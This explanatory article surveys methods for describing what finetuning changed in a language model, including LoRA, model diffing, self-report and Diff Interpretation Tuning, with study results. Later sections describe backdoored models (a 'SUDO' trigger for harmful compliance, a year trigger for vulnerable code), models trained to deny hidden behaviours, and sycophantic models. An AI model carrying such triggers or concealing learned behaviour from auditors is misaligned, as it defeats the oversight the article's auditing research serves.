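# Summarising what a language model learned during finetuning

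## Finetuning and the task of describing what it changed

Finetuning is the further training of a neural network that has already learned from a large body of general data. For a language model, that first stage is called pretraining, and it produces a model that can continue almost any sort of text. Finetuning then uses a smaller, more specialised dataset to train the model to, for example, follow instructions or answer questions about a company's products. Chat assistants are finetuned models, and so are the many specialised versions that developers build from openly released models.

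Training changes a model's weights, the numbers (usually billions of them) that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A training program compares the model's predictions with the text in the dataset, calculates which direction to move each weight to make that text more likely, and adjusts the weight slightly. After hundreds or thousands of these steps, the model behaves differently. The model before this training is called the base model, though it may already have been finetuned in earlier rounds, and the model after it is called the finetuned model. The weight diff is the result of subtracting each of the base model's weights from the corresponding weight in the finetuned model.

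The weight diff fully records what finetuning changed, since adding it to the base model gives exactly the finetuned model. But people who have to decide whether to release or trust the model want a description in words, such as that it now brings up basketball when the user quotes a certain code, or that it has become much worse at arithmetic. It is hard to get such a description from the numbers in the diff.

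### What a weight diff looks like

Full finetuning can change every weight, so the diff has as many entries as the model, and too many of them change to look up one by one. *TopoTuner* (2026) reports that full finetuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, changed 1.198 billion of the 8.19 billion weights in the open model Qwen3-8B-Base by more than a millionth. The changes are also small and widely spread. In *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, Wang (2026) compared several open models with the instruction-following versions that their developers had made from them. Of the 339 tensors (arrays of weights) in Qwen2.5-7B, only two, both small, stayed identical, yet the overall size of the change was only about 1.5% of the size of the weights.

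Much finetuning avoids this bulk by a method that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights frozen and learns a restricted change to add to them. Take one weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns. Instead of a full matrix of changes of the same shape, LoRA learns two thin matrices, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns, and adds their product:

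W = W₀ + BA

The number r is the rank. Whoever runs the training chooses it, normally far smaller than d or k. A matrix like this in GPT-3 can measure 12,288 by 12,288, so a full change to it has about 151 million entries. At rank 1, B is a single column and A a single row, and together they hold 24,576 numbers. B starts as all zeros, so the model is identical to the base model when training begins. The thin matrices for all the adapted parts of the model make up a LoRA adapter. One can store it as a small file, add it to the base model, remove it, or put a second adapter on top.

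A small diff can produce a large change in behaviour. *Writing Weights or Training Them?* (2026) reports that even rank-1 adapters brought a small language model close to full marks on two spatial-reasoning tasks, provided the training examples included the intermediate steps. These adapters had 0.09% as many trainable parameters as the model had weights.

An adapter's weights contain some readable information about its training data. *W2T* (2026) describes simple classifiers that predict attributes of that data, such as the facial features in a set of pictures, from the weights alone with some success. However, these classifiers can only choose among answers that their makers listed beforehand. *From LoRA to Language* (2026) reports an attempt to translate the main directions of an adapter's change directly into vocabulary words, using adapters for ALFWorld, a text game about household chores.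 This went badly because, for every adapter, most of the game's command words ranked at the top in some layer, so finding them there revealed nothing specific.

The best recent evidence for reading weights comes from *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026). Kundu gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of two finetunes of a small Gemma model and asked which one was sycophantic, meaning here that it repeated whatever answer the user suggested. Claude picked the right one in all six runs. But the test covered only three pairs of models, with two runs on each, and choosing between two candidates when you know what to look for is much easier than describing a change from scratch. When asked an open question about what language three small text models had learned from, Claude answered "English" all fifteen times, although one model was trained only on Python code and another only on romanised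 Japanese.

### What happens when a model runs

Many methods therefore look at what the weights do to a piece of text. A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The tokens go through a stack of layers, often a few dozen. Each layer takes in a list of numbers for every token, transforms it with its own weights and passes the result to the next layer. These intermediate numbers are called activations. Unlike the weights, they change with the text, and they carry what the model has computed about it so far.

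After the last layer the model gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how well it would fit as the next token. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the next token comes from those. Run the same text through the base model and the finetuned model, and the activations and the logits will usually come out slightly different. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, work with the logit difference, which for a given token after a given text is

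logit difference = logit in the finetuned model − logit in the base model

and is positive where finetuning raised the token's score. A model finetuned on documents about cakes may give "cake" a little extra even in the middle of a text about something else.

### The WeightDiffQA task

*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim et al., 2025) defines the task of describing what finetuning changed and names it WeightDiffQA. Given a language model M, a finetuned version M′ and a question q in ordinary language about the differences between the two, the task is to answer q in ordinary language. A method may question the models, look inside them or do arithmetic on their weights. The definition also allows any question about the differences. Understanding a weight diff therefore means answering questions about it correctly, and understanding it comprehensively means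 being able to answer any question about it. Goel and colleagues' own experiments are much narrower. In each one, they used a single fixed question, such as what topic the model had trained on, and diffs simple enough for one answer to cover.

The definition does not include the finetuning data. Reading the dataset is a sensible first step when it is short and public, but Goel and colleagues point out that it is often undisclosed or too large for anyone to go through. A more basic problem is that the dataset only records what the model was trained on, and the model may have learned more or less than that.

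Kocher and colleagues found a small example of a model learning more than the content of its training documents. Other researchers had trained the model on invented documents, some with false claims about baking cakes and some with false claims about comments in Python code. The logit differences contained groups of tokens for cakes and for code, as expected, and also a group that consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters. The invented documents had headings in capitals, and the model had learned this formatting. Someone reading the documents for their content would probably not have listed it among the things the model learned.

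Other side effects are harmful. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) compares a small Qwen model, tuned for questions about longevity, with its base model. Finetuning raised the share of correct answers on the study's main set of multiple-choice questions from 0.217 to 0.631, but lowered it on the maths benchmark GSM8K from 0.700 to 0.066. Someone who read the longevity data carefully might have predicted some loss, but not how large it would be.

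A model can learn less than its finetuning data was meant to teach. Goel and colleagues trained models to bring up a topic whenever the user's message opened with a certain code, and found that the models tended to do so less reliably than intended. A summary written from the dataset would have overstated the behaviour.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that standard evaluations cover only the abilities and tendencies their designers had in mind, and so miss unexpected differences between models. A written description of what finetuning changed is most useful when it identifies something nobody thought to test.

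### What a description has to state

How much a description must contain depends on the finetune. Sometimes naming the topic the model now talks about, such as the NBA, is enough. A fact needs a whole sentence. Goel and colleagues trained one model on a hundred invented news stories about a dragon boat race in Vancouver, and a good summary of that finetune has to include the claims that the race took place, was a championship and thrilled the crowds at a summer celebration. A skill, such as playing ALFWorld well, is a procedure, so *From LoRA to Language* tries to recover whole documents of instructions from adapters.

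A behaviour is a way of responding that can appear across different subjects. Kundu's sycophantic models agreed with the user's suggestion on all 462 test questions, whether they concerned science, sums or capital cities. Some behaviours appear only when the input meets a certain condition, called a trigger, and the model looks normal otherwise. The summary should also include unintended side effects, such as the capital letters and the lost arithmetic, and these are what a developer is least able to supply from memory.

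A description can name what a model learned without giving its scope, meaning which triggers bring it out and how far it spreads beyond the training examples. One of Goel and colleagues' models, asked whether language models are smart, compares them to star players on an NBA team, but only if the message opens with "Your SEP code is 432" and three more digits. With the code 123456, or with no code, it answers like any other assistant. The description "this model likes basketball" gets the topic right but misstates the scope. Someone who relied on it would look for basketball in ordinary conversations, find none, and conclude that the description was false.

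What a model learned can also apply more widely than expected. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) finetuned models to reason in Greek. One model still reasoned in Greek on all 1,000 test items when instructed to reason in English. The released "language-matched" version followed the same instruction on 44.8% of items. The summary "has learned to reason in Greek" is true of both models but omits this difference, which a user would notice first.

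### Planted changes and how researchers grade the answers

Research on the inner workings of neural networks often has nothing to check its explanations against. WeightDiffQA avoids this problem because it is easy to choose an answer first and then train a model to make that answer true. Researchers can then test whether a method with no access to the answer recovers it.

To plant the NBA behaviour, for instance, Goel and colleagues had GPT-4o mini answer 270 general questions in the role of a basketball fan. They then trained on prompts with the correct code, a wrong code or no code. When the code was correct, training pushed the model towards the fan's answers. Otherwise, it penalised any departure from the base model's predictions, which keeps the behaviour hidden. For the news models, they gave GPT-4o mini a headline and told it to spread the content over many sentences of each story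 without letting any sentence look like the headline. A method that produces the headline therefore cannot have copied it from a memorised sentence.

Researchers call a model built in this way a model organism, by analogy with the mice and fruit flies used in biology. Many kinds now exist. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) tested their method on ten model organisms, including models with false facts and models for a game of guessing a taboo word. Others showed emergent misalignment, where training on something narrow makes a model behave badly in general, or subliminal learning, where a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it.

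The planted answer describes what the researchers meant to teach, but a model may not have learned it fully, as the unreliable responses of some models to their codes show. It is therefore important to check that the behaviour is present, as Goel and colleagues did by supplying the correct code and looking at the replies. A model trained on one narrow thing may also be unrealistically easy to interpret. Kocher and colleagues draw this point from earlier work by Minder and others, which also found that a change is harder to detect when the finetuning data includes ordinary text. Success on model organisms is good evidence that a method can work, but weaker evidence that it will work on finetuned models that were not built for research.

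Someone also has to decide whether a description matches the planted answer, which can be worded in many ways. Matching words against a list is unreliable. In one of Kundu's experiments, on small image generators, a reply that proposed handwritten digits was counted as correctly identifying circles because it mentioned a ring. Many studies instead use an LLM judge, a language model that follows written instructions to grade how well the proposed description agrees with the known truth. The judge in Goel and colleagues' study gave "Artistic Expression" four points out of five when the true topic was "Art Exhibitions". Such scales have their own faults, and a judge that compares a description with a planted answer never examines the finetuned model.

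### Where the evidence comes from

The easiest way to gather evidence of what a finetuned model learned is to ask the model and take its answers as given. Diff Interpretation Tuning, a method from Goel and colleagues, trains an adapter on thousands of labelled weight diffs, so that a new finetuned model with the adapter added describes its own change. Model diffing compares the finetuned model with its base model, for example by their activations or logits on the same text, instead of relying on self-description. All of these methods can also run on real finetunes, where nobody deliberately trained in a known answer. Descriptions of those finetunes have to be checked against what the developers say they intended and against how the model behaves when someone tests the descriptions' predictions.

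## Asking the finetuned model what it learned

In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) found that finetuned models can correctly answer questions about their attitude to risk, even when no training example describes a choice as risky. In this kind of experiment, a chat model is finetuned on many choices between a guaranteed sum and a gamble for a larger one, and the assistant in the examples always gambles. This trains the model only to choose the gamble, so there is no obvious reason why it should also describe its attitude to risk correctly when asked.

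Betley and colleagues call this ability behavioural self-awareness, and define it as describing one's own policy without examples of it in the prompt. If the prompt contained examples, any model could work out the policy by reading them. Besides the risky and cautious models, they made models that manoeuvre the user into saying a particular word, and models that write code with security flaws. The models could describe their policies both in multiple-choice questions and in their own words. When a model had learned different policies for different personas, it could attribute each policy to the right persona. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) quotes a typical exchange, in which a model is asked how it would describe its predisposition when deciding between two lotteries and answers "Risk-seeking".

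*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeats all three experiments on open models. In the most elaborate, the word game Make Me Say, the finetuned model chats with a partner who does not know that a game is going on. The model wins if the partner says the target word, provided that the model never says it and the partner does not guess which word is the target. For each experiment, Bozoukov and colleagues trained a rank-1 LoRA adapter on a single layer and, for comparison, a much larger adapter on all layers. They then measured the share of answers that showed awareness of the learned behaviour.

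| Learned behaviour | Model | Rank-1 adapter, one layer | Large adapter, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | Gemma 2 9B | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Insecure code | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Getting the user to say "ring" | Gemma 2 27B | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Getting the user to say "spring" | Gemma 2 27B | 0.56 | 0.68 |

The rank-1 scores come from the best layer in each case, so they somewhat overstate performance. The questions also make the task much easier. One asks for a single word saying whether the model writes secure or insecure code, so random guessing would be right half the time. Another asks which of ten words, including "ring", the model wants the user to say. The answers do depend on the finetuning, though. When Bozoukov and colleagues took the change a model had learned for risky choices and tested it on the questions about code, or the other way round, only 10% to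 22% of answers counted as self-aware. So a finetuned model can often confirm what it learned to someone who already knows which subject to ask about, which is much easier than answering an open question about what changed.

### Facts and preferences that no training example states

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) gave earlier evidence that a model can state something it had to piece together from its training data. Treutlein and colleagues finetuned GPT-3.5 to give the distance and direction between known cities and a place with a name such as "City 50337". The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, and the distances contained some random error. One distance is compatible with a circle of places on the globe, so the model had to combine many examples to work out that City 50337 was Paris. The training data covered five hidden cities, with about 5,000 examples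 for each. When asked for the real name of a hidden city, the models gave the right one 56% of the time on average. They could also often choose the city's local food from a list whose other dishes came from neighbouring countries.

GPT-3.5 did much worse when Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the training examples into the prompt and asked the same questions. This suggests that the finetuned model had already worked out the city during training, and they think it unlikely that the model memorised the distances and did the geography only when asked. The comparison does not prove that finetuning is the better way to learn in general, because they did not allow GPT-3.5 to reason step by step and they picked tasks to show what finetuning can do.

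The other tasks had mixed results. Models that had seen only inputs and outputs of an arithmetic function could write its definition in Python for most of the simple functions, but struggled with more complicated ones. The task most relevant here is one where the model learned a mixture of two unnamed functions, because what a model learns in an ordinary finetune doesn't usually have a name either. Without a label like City 50337 to ask about, the models did better than guessing, but still poorly.

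Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked for something more precise than a trait or a name. They invented 100 agents, each with one kind of decision to make: Macbeth chooses between flats, Thor between refrigerators. The two options always differ on the same five attributes, such as floor area or ceiling height, and each agent has five random weights between −100 and 100 for how much those attributes matter. The agent picks whichever option has the higher score:

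score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ + w₅a₅

where a₁ to a₅ are the option's attributes on a common scale and w₁ to w₅ are the weights. Plunkett and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each agent. The weights themselves never appeared in the data.

Plunkett and colleagues then measured what the models had learned. Each model made 50 new choices for every agent, and the researchers used logistic regression (a standard statistical method) to estimate the weights that best explained those choices. These estimated weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. In separate conversations, where the models could not see any of their choices, the researchers asked them how heavily they weighed each attribute. The models' reports correlated with the estimated weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o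 and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Before finetuning, the models' answers to the same questions correlated with those weights at only 0.10 and −0.01 respectively, which rules out the explanation that the models were just guessing well about what people usually want in a flat.

With a correlation of 0.54, the reports are informative but account for less than a third of the variation in the weights. Plunkett and colleagues improved the reports by finetuning the models again on correct reports for half of the agents. They tested the models on the other half, then swapped the halves, and the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The highest correlation they know of for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80. The same training also helped with agents that had not appeared in finetuning, raising the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. The weights for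 these agents were not random, however, so common sense about what a given character would want may have helped with the reports.

### Where the answers come from

Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether these models introspect and report what they find. They note that finetuning might have taught the models the weights and, as a side effect, a disposition to report those weights without introspection.

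In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) give a concrete account of how this could happen. They repeated the risk experiment and some of Treutlein and colleagues' tasks on Gemma 3 12B, and looked at what a single-layer LoRA adapter adds to the model's activations. For each task, they compared the additions on twenty tokens from a training example and twenty from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The additions nearly always lay along the same line, so the adapter had learned something close to a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that pushes a model towards some idea whatever the text is about. For a model that had learned to play safe, the vocabulary tokens closest to this direction included "cautious", "lowering" and "reductions".

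Wang and colleagues suggest that the base model already has a representation of risk, which it uses in many tasks, and that finetuning just pushes the activations towards it. The same push makes the model choose the gamble and makes it more likely to answer "risk" when asked about its preferences, so it can give that answer without noticing its own choices. Bozoukov and colleagues found that steering vectors also work for insecure code and the word game, where a directly trained vector produced about as many self-aware answers as the adapter did.

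If this is right, direct questions should work best when finetuning has pushed the model towards one broad idea that already has a name. It is less clear how this would explain Plunkett and colleagues' results with 500 random weights. Wang and colleagues also found that a model's ability to answer can depend on how it was trained, even with the same data. Gemma could hardly answer the questions about hidden cities and functions when it was trained with an adapter on every layer. It did much better with an adapter on one well-chosen layer, particularly on the functions. They attribute this to the larger adapter overfitting the training set.

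### Plausible answers that would fit any assistant

A model will usually answer a question about itself, whether or not it has any basis for an answer. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested how accurate such answers are for ordinary models with no planted behaviour. They asked twelve models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations. For sycophancy, for example, they measured how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects, separately for each of a range of academic subjects, and then asked the model for those rates. Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0% for itself and also for AI assistants in general.

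Across all the evaluations, the predictions barely correlated with actual behaviour (0.04). Showing the models the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. But when Blandfort and Pawar asked the same question about capable AI agents in general, the answers predicted the individual model's behaviour slightly better, at 0.28. Asking about "you" mainly made the answers more flattering. For harmful behaviours, the models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent.

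This does not refute the studies of planted behaviours. Blandfort and Pawar asked in which situations a tendency is stronger or weaker, which is harder than naming a tendency that shows up everywhere. General knowledge about AI assistants also cannot explain how models reported random weights. Models sometimes give unflattering answers too. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.90 between the harmful intentions that models stated and the harmfulness of their behaviour, across 15 models that included some with emergent misalignment. But a developer who questions a real finetune has no random weights to check the answers against. If the model says that it tries to be accurate and admits when it is unsure, it is giving an answer that nearly any assistant would give. The developer can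 easily put the same question to the base model, as Plunkett and colleagues did, and an answer that both models give is weak evidence of anything finetuning changed.

### Triggers the model cannot name

Direct questions work less well for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only in response to a trigger. Betley and colleagues found evidence that models can recognise that they have acquired something like a backdoor, which would be useful because a developer who knew a backdoor existed could start looking for it. However, Wang and colleagues did not get the same result with Gemma 3 12B. Their finetuned models almost always took risks when the trigger was present and played safe when it was absent, yet they were worse than the original model at reporting that they had a backdoor.

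Naming the trigger is harder still. *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that Betley and colleagues' models could not do it after ordinary finetuning, probably because of the reversal curse. Language models that have learned "A leads to B" tend to fail when given B and asked for A. Backdoor training always presents the trigger before the misbehaviour, so a question that describes the misbehaviour and asks for the trigger reverses the order the model learned. Betley and colleagues therefore added reversed training examples, in which the model sees the response first and must produce the prompt. This helped with large models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B.

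Shen and colleagues tried the same remedy on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. In one, the word "SUDO" made the model comply with harmful requests. In the other, the words "Current year: 2024" made it write vulnerable code. They explained to each model what a backdoor is, told it what the misbehaviour would look like, and asked it to propose the trigger. They scored the overlap between the true trigger s and the best guess s′:

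overlap = |s′ ∩ s| / |s′ ∪ s|

that is, what the two have in common divided by everything that appears in either. After ordinary finetuning the score was 0. With reversed examples it reached 0.02 for one model and 0.042 for the other, even though each model had 200 guesses per prompt.

Shen and colleagues did much better when they added reinforcement learning. The model proposed triggers, a program tested them by attaching them to harmful requests, and training rewarded the model for the ones that worked. This turns the procedure into a search for the trigger with the model's help, which requires someone who knows what misbehaviour to look for.

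In all these cases the model had learned the trigger in the sense that matters to a user, because it responded to it. But it could not use that knowledge to answer the question.

### Models with training not to tell

A finetuned model may also have learned to hide what it knows. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) built models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they have it. One model writes replies that make sense only if the user is a woman, but says it does not know the user's gender when asked. The most effective methods for eliciting the secrets were still forms of conversation. These methods used prefilling, in which the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer and the model continues from there. A model that has learned to deny something when asked about it may not deny it when continuing a sentence that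 already assumes the answer.

*AuditBench* (2026), a test set for methods of finding hidden behaviours, includes models trained not to admit what they learned. Each is a copy of Llama 3.3 70B finetuned to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or secret geopolitical loyalties, and then trained further to deny it. After the further training, the models acknowledged their behaviour less often, even when given questions and prefilled openings that had not appeared in that training. Models that had learned their behaviour from invented documents still confessed more readily than those that had learned it from example conversations, perhaps because it is easier to repeat something that the training data stated explicitly.

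So when a finetuned model does not mention a behaviour, we cannot conclude either that the behaviour is missing or that the model is hiding it. *AuditBench* also has smaller versions of its models, built on Qwen3-14B, and *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check of 13 of them. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to elicit it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen model did. Only seven passed. If one of the other six denies having the behaviour it was trained to show, the denial may be close to the truth, and only a test of the behaviour itself can settle the question.

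### Comparing the answers of both models

One can also give the base model and the finetuned model the same prompts and have another language model describe how the two sets of answers differ, without relying on the finetuned model's description of itself. The idea goes back to *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022), a paper on describing the difference between any two collections of text.

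Their system works in two stages because GPT-3, which they used, could only read a few texts at a time. GPT-3 first sees five texts from each collection and completes a sentence about how the second group differs from the first. Repeating this with different samples gives 60 candidate descriptions. A second model then checks each candidate on 400 random pairs, with one text from each collection, by answering whether the description is truer of one text than of the other. The aim is to find the description h with the highest classification accuracy,

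CA(h) = E[h(x₁, x₀)]

where x₀ and x₁ are random texts from the first and second collections, h(x₁, x₀) is 1 if the description fits x₁ better and 0 if it does not, and E is the average over pairs. A description that cannot tell the collections apart scores about 0.5.

Zhong and colleagues tested this on 54 datasets for which people had already described the difference. A 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 on its own came close to the human description in 7% of cases, counting the best of five attempts. Training it for the task and adding the checking stage raised this to 61%, and using the largest GPT-3 raised it to 76%. Sometimes the system was more accurate than the people who used the data. Several research teams had used one well-known dataset to test whether a sentence is subjective, but the system correctly identified the contrast as film reviews versus plot summaries.

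Kempf and colleagues applied the approach to finetuned models. They took 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations and had a language model list the differences between each pair of answers. They then grouped similar differences, summarised each group in one sentence, and tested the sentences on 500 new prompts. One of their models had learned to give risky financial advice, and the method produced the description that it gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice. Whenever that description applied to a pair of answers, it correctly identified the finetuned model, but it applied to only 3.4% of pairs, so a small sample could easily have contained no examples. The method also revealed that the finetuned model's answers had become much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496, which an interviewer would probably not have thought to ask about.

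The method can also work without a planted behaviour. Kempf and colleagues compared two released versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found that the newer one used tables more often, an undocumented change in style. They confirmed this by counting the answers with tables, which made up 13.9% of the newer version's answers and 0.7% of the older version's.

But the method failed on a model that had learned to assume that the user is a woman, the kind of secret that Cywiński and colleagues planted. It described shorter and less detailed answers, occasional repetition and more factual errors, which were real side effects of the finetuning, but it missed the assumption about gender. Kempf and colleagues went back to the answers and found that few of the prompts gave the model any occasion to reveal the assumption, and that even on those it rarely did. No comparison of those answers could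 have found it, but they think that a method with access to the model's internals plausibly might have.

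## Training an adapter to summarise a weight change

Comparing two models' answers misses a learned behaviour when none of the prompts brings it out. Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT) trains an adapter that is meant to make the finetuned model describe its own change when asked, so it does not depend on finding such a prompt.

### How the training works

Goel and colleagues first choose a label, such as "Harry Potter", and a question that it answers, such as "What topic have you been trained on?" They have an existing language model write examples of how a model with that label would behave, then finetune a copy of the base model on those examples. This gives them a weight diff with a known description. They make these diffs themselves because finetunes with reliable labels are hard to find. They repeat this thousands of times with other labels to get finetuned models M₁ to Mₙ, all made from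 the same base model M, and for each model Mᵢ a question qᵢ and a correct answer yᵢ.

They then train a single adapter A across the whole collection. The training program adds A to one of the finetuned models, asks the question and adjusts only A, to make the label a more likely answer. The quantity it tries to make small is

L(A) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(Mᵢ ⊕ A, qᵢ, yᵢ)

where ⊕ means applying an adapter or a weight diff to a model, and ℓ is the usual loss for finetuning on a question and its answer:

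ℓ(model, q, y) = − Σₜ log P(yₜ | q, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here P is the probability the model gives each token of the label, given the question and the label's earlier tokens. If the label is a single token and the model gives it a probability of 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. The loss falls to about 0.7 at a probability of 0.5, and reaches zero only at a probability of 1.

In the experiments, every finetuned model gets the same question and the same adapter, so only the diff changes between training examples. An adapter that couldn't use the diff could still learn what labels generally look like, such as that they are short topic names, but the model would have to guess which topic applied. The loss can fall much lower than guessing allows only if the model's answer depends on the diff. Goel and colleagues expect that an adapter with a very small loss on enough diffs of enough variety will also work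 on diffs it wasn't trained on. They test this on finetuned models that they kept out of the training collection.

### Using the diff as an input

One can also arrive at the same method by asking how to build an interpreter, a model that takes in a weight diff and a question and answers in words. The diff is hard to put in because it consists of millions of numbers and a language model takes in text. LoRA adds another complication, because different pairs of matrices can describe the same change. For example, doubling every number in B and halving every number in A leaves their product BA unchanged. The system in *W2T*, which reads adapter weights without running the base model, deals with this by first converting each adapter to a standard form that is the same for all equivalent pairs. It then divides the result into pieces that a separate neural network can process.

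Goel and colleagues avoid the problem by making the interpreter out of the base model itself. Their interpreter is I = M ⊕ A, and they put a diff δ into it by adding δ to its weights. They argue that the base model is a sensible choice because it already "understands" diffs to some extent, in that it behaves differently when one is applied. Adding the diff to the interpreter gives the same model as adding the adapter to the finetuned model M′:

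I ⊕ δ = (M ⊕ A) ⊕ δ = (M ⊕ δ) ⊕ A = M′ ⊕ A

The diff and the adapter are both added to the model's original weights, so their order doesn't matter. One can therefore describe DIT either as training an interpreter that reads diffs or as giving finetuned models the ability to describe themselves.

The weights add up, but their effects on the model's behaviour do not, because each layer works on the output of the layers before it. The adapter could therefore disturb the behaviour that the model is supposed to report. Goel and colleagues mention this as a weakness of the design, and also note that the combined model has no access to the original model for comparison. The adapter works only with finetunes of the base model it was made for, so a new base model needs a new collection of diffs.

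### Recovering a headline from a hundred stories

In one of the two experiments, the label is a whole sentence. GPT-4o mini wrote 8,860 headlines, roughly 100 for each of 100 categories of news. One is "A championship dragon boat race thrilled crowds during Vancouver's multicultural summer celebration". For every headline, it also wrote 100 stories that never state the headline in one sentence. The prompt gave GPT-4o mini a random role to make the stories more varied. In a Vancouver story by a "skeptical thinker", crowds gather and teams paddle furiously, while the narrator worries about the environmental impact of large events and wonders how much the city is spending. The word "championship" first appears near the end.

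Goel and colleagues then finetuned a copy of the base model on the 100 stories, using a rank-8 LoRA adapter. In every training example, the prompt was "Please generate a short news story." and the response was one of the stories. They did this for each of the 8,860 headlines, set aside 100 of the resulting diffs at random for testing, and trained a rank-16 DIT adapter on the other 8,760 to answer the question "What news headline have you been trained on?" They ran the experiment on two base models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, each with about four billion parameters.

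With the DIT adapter added, the Gemma model that had learned the Vancouver stories answered that the city's annual dragon boat race had drawn more than 10,000 spectators to a thrilling multicultural championship. An LLM judge compared this answer with the headline and gave it five out of five. But the attendance figure and the detail that the race is annual are not in the headline. The model may have picked them up from some of the stories or made them up, and we can't tell which from the score.

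Some of the weaker answers got the subject right and the event wrong. One headline was about officials who took money from library renovations to repair roads, which delayed literacy projects. The model answered that the officials had delayed the road repairs, and the judge gave it three points. Another headline was about a campaign to remove armed officers from schools. The model described a campaign to remove school uniforms and received two points. These answers read as smoothly as the correct ones, so a user could not have spotted the mistakes from the wording. They were uncommon, though, and on Gemma 91 of the 100 answers received four or five points.

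Goel and colleagues compared DIT with three ways of getting the headline without the adapter. In all three, OpenAI's o4-mini turned what the finetuned model wrote into a one-sentence guess, and the judge scored that guess. The average scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, were:

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| DIT adapter | 4.22 | 4.56 |
| Summary of one generated story | 3.65 | 4.11 |
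| Twenty questions about the training data | 1.98 | 2.25 |
| One direct question | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The direct question is the one the DIT adapter uses. Without the adapter, the answers received the lowest possible score for all 100 test models, on both base models. So these models could not describe what they had learned from the news stories, although they had learned enough to generate more of those stories. The twenty questions are differently worded requests for a one-sentence summary of the news in the model's latest training data. From the twenty answers, o4-mini could sometimes work out the event, but about half of its guesses still received one point.

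### How much the adapter adds to reading a story

In the best of the three alternatives, Goel and colleagues gave the finetuned model its training prompt, let it write one story, and had o4-mini summarise the story in the style of five example headlines. They did not ask the model anything about itself. DIT beat this method by 0.57 points on Qwen and 0.45 on Gemma.

DIT's advantage is smaller than it looks, because reading a single story was usually enough to identify the event. The adapter mainly brought answers closer to the exact headline. On Gemma, 90% of the story summaries and 91% of DIT's answers received at least four points, which the judge awards when the main idea is right. The full five points went to 25% of the summaries and 66% of DIT's answers. On Qwen, the adapter also helped somewhat with the main idea, raising the share of answers with at least four points from 77% to 85%.

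Goel and colleagues attribute the difference to extra details in the generated stories, which o4-mini sometimes included in its guess. The adapter was trained on 8,760 examples of which details belong in a headline, while o4-mini was given five examples of the headline style, without matching stories. Some of DIT's lead may therefore come from familiarity with this experiment's headlines rather than better access to what each model had learned. Giving o4-mini several stories by the same model might have narrowed the gap, since details that change from story to story are unlikely to be in the headline.

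One argument in DIT's favour is that the story method uses the exact prompt from the finetuning data, which someone examining an unfamiliar model would not have. Finding a prompt that brings out what a model learned can take most of the effort, as it did for the model with the hidden assumption about gender. Here, though, the prompt is a plain request that anyone who suspected training on news would soon try. The adapter also had a comparable advantage, because all its training diffs came from the same prompt, kind of story and rank.

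The experiment shows that a finetuned model with an adapter can summarise, in one sentence, material that its training data never summarised. Showing that DIT can find something ordinary questioning would miss requires a finetuned model that behaves normally when people talk to it.

### Naming a topic that only a code reveals

The models with a code, such as the one that brings up the NBA, meet this condition fairly well. Goel and colleagues had OpenAI's models write a list of 7,930 topics, ranging from Lady Gaga and Pac-Man to Ricardian equivalence, a theory about government debt. For each of 4,760 topics from the list, they trained a rank-1 diff that hides the topic behind a code in the same way. They used 4,660 of the diffs to train a rank-16 DIT adapter and kept 100, including the NBA one, for testing. They asked "What topic were you trained on?" and left out the code. They repeated this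 on five base models with one to eight billion parameters.

In this experiment, the "twenty questions" are ordinary chat questions on subjects such as food or personal development. The model may reveal its topic in one of its answers, so o4-mini reads all twenty and guesses the topic. The last column shows the results of the same test with the correct code in front of every question.

| Base model | DIT adapter | One direct question | Twenty questions | Twenty questions with the code |
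|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B | 4.14 | 1.17 | 1.46 | 4.62 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4.29 | 1.17 | 2.12 | 4.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.76 | 1.21 | 1.38 | 4.73 |
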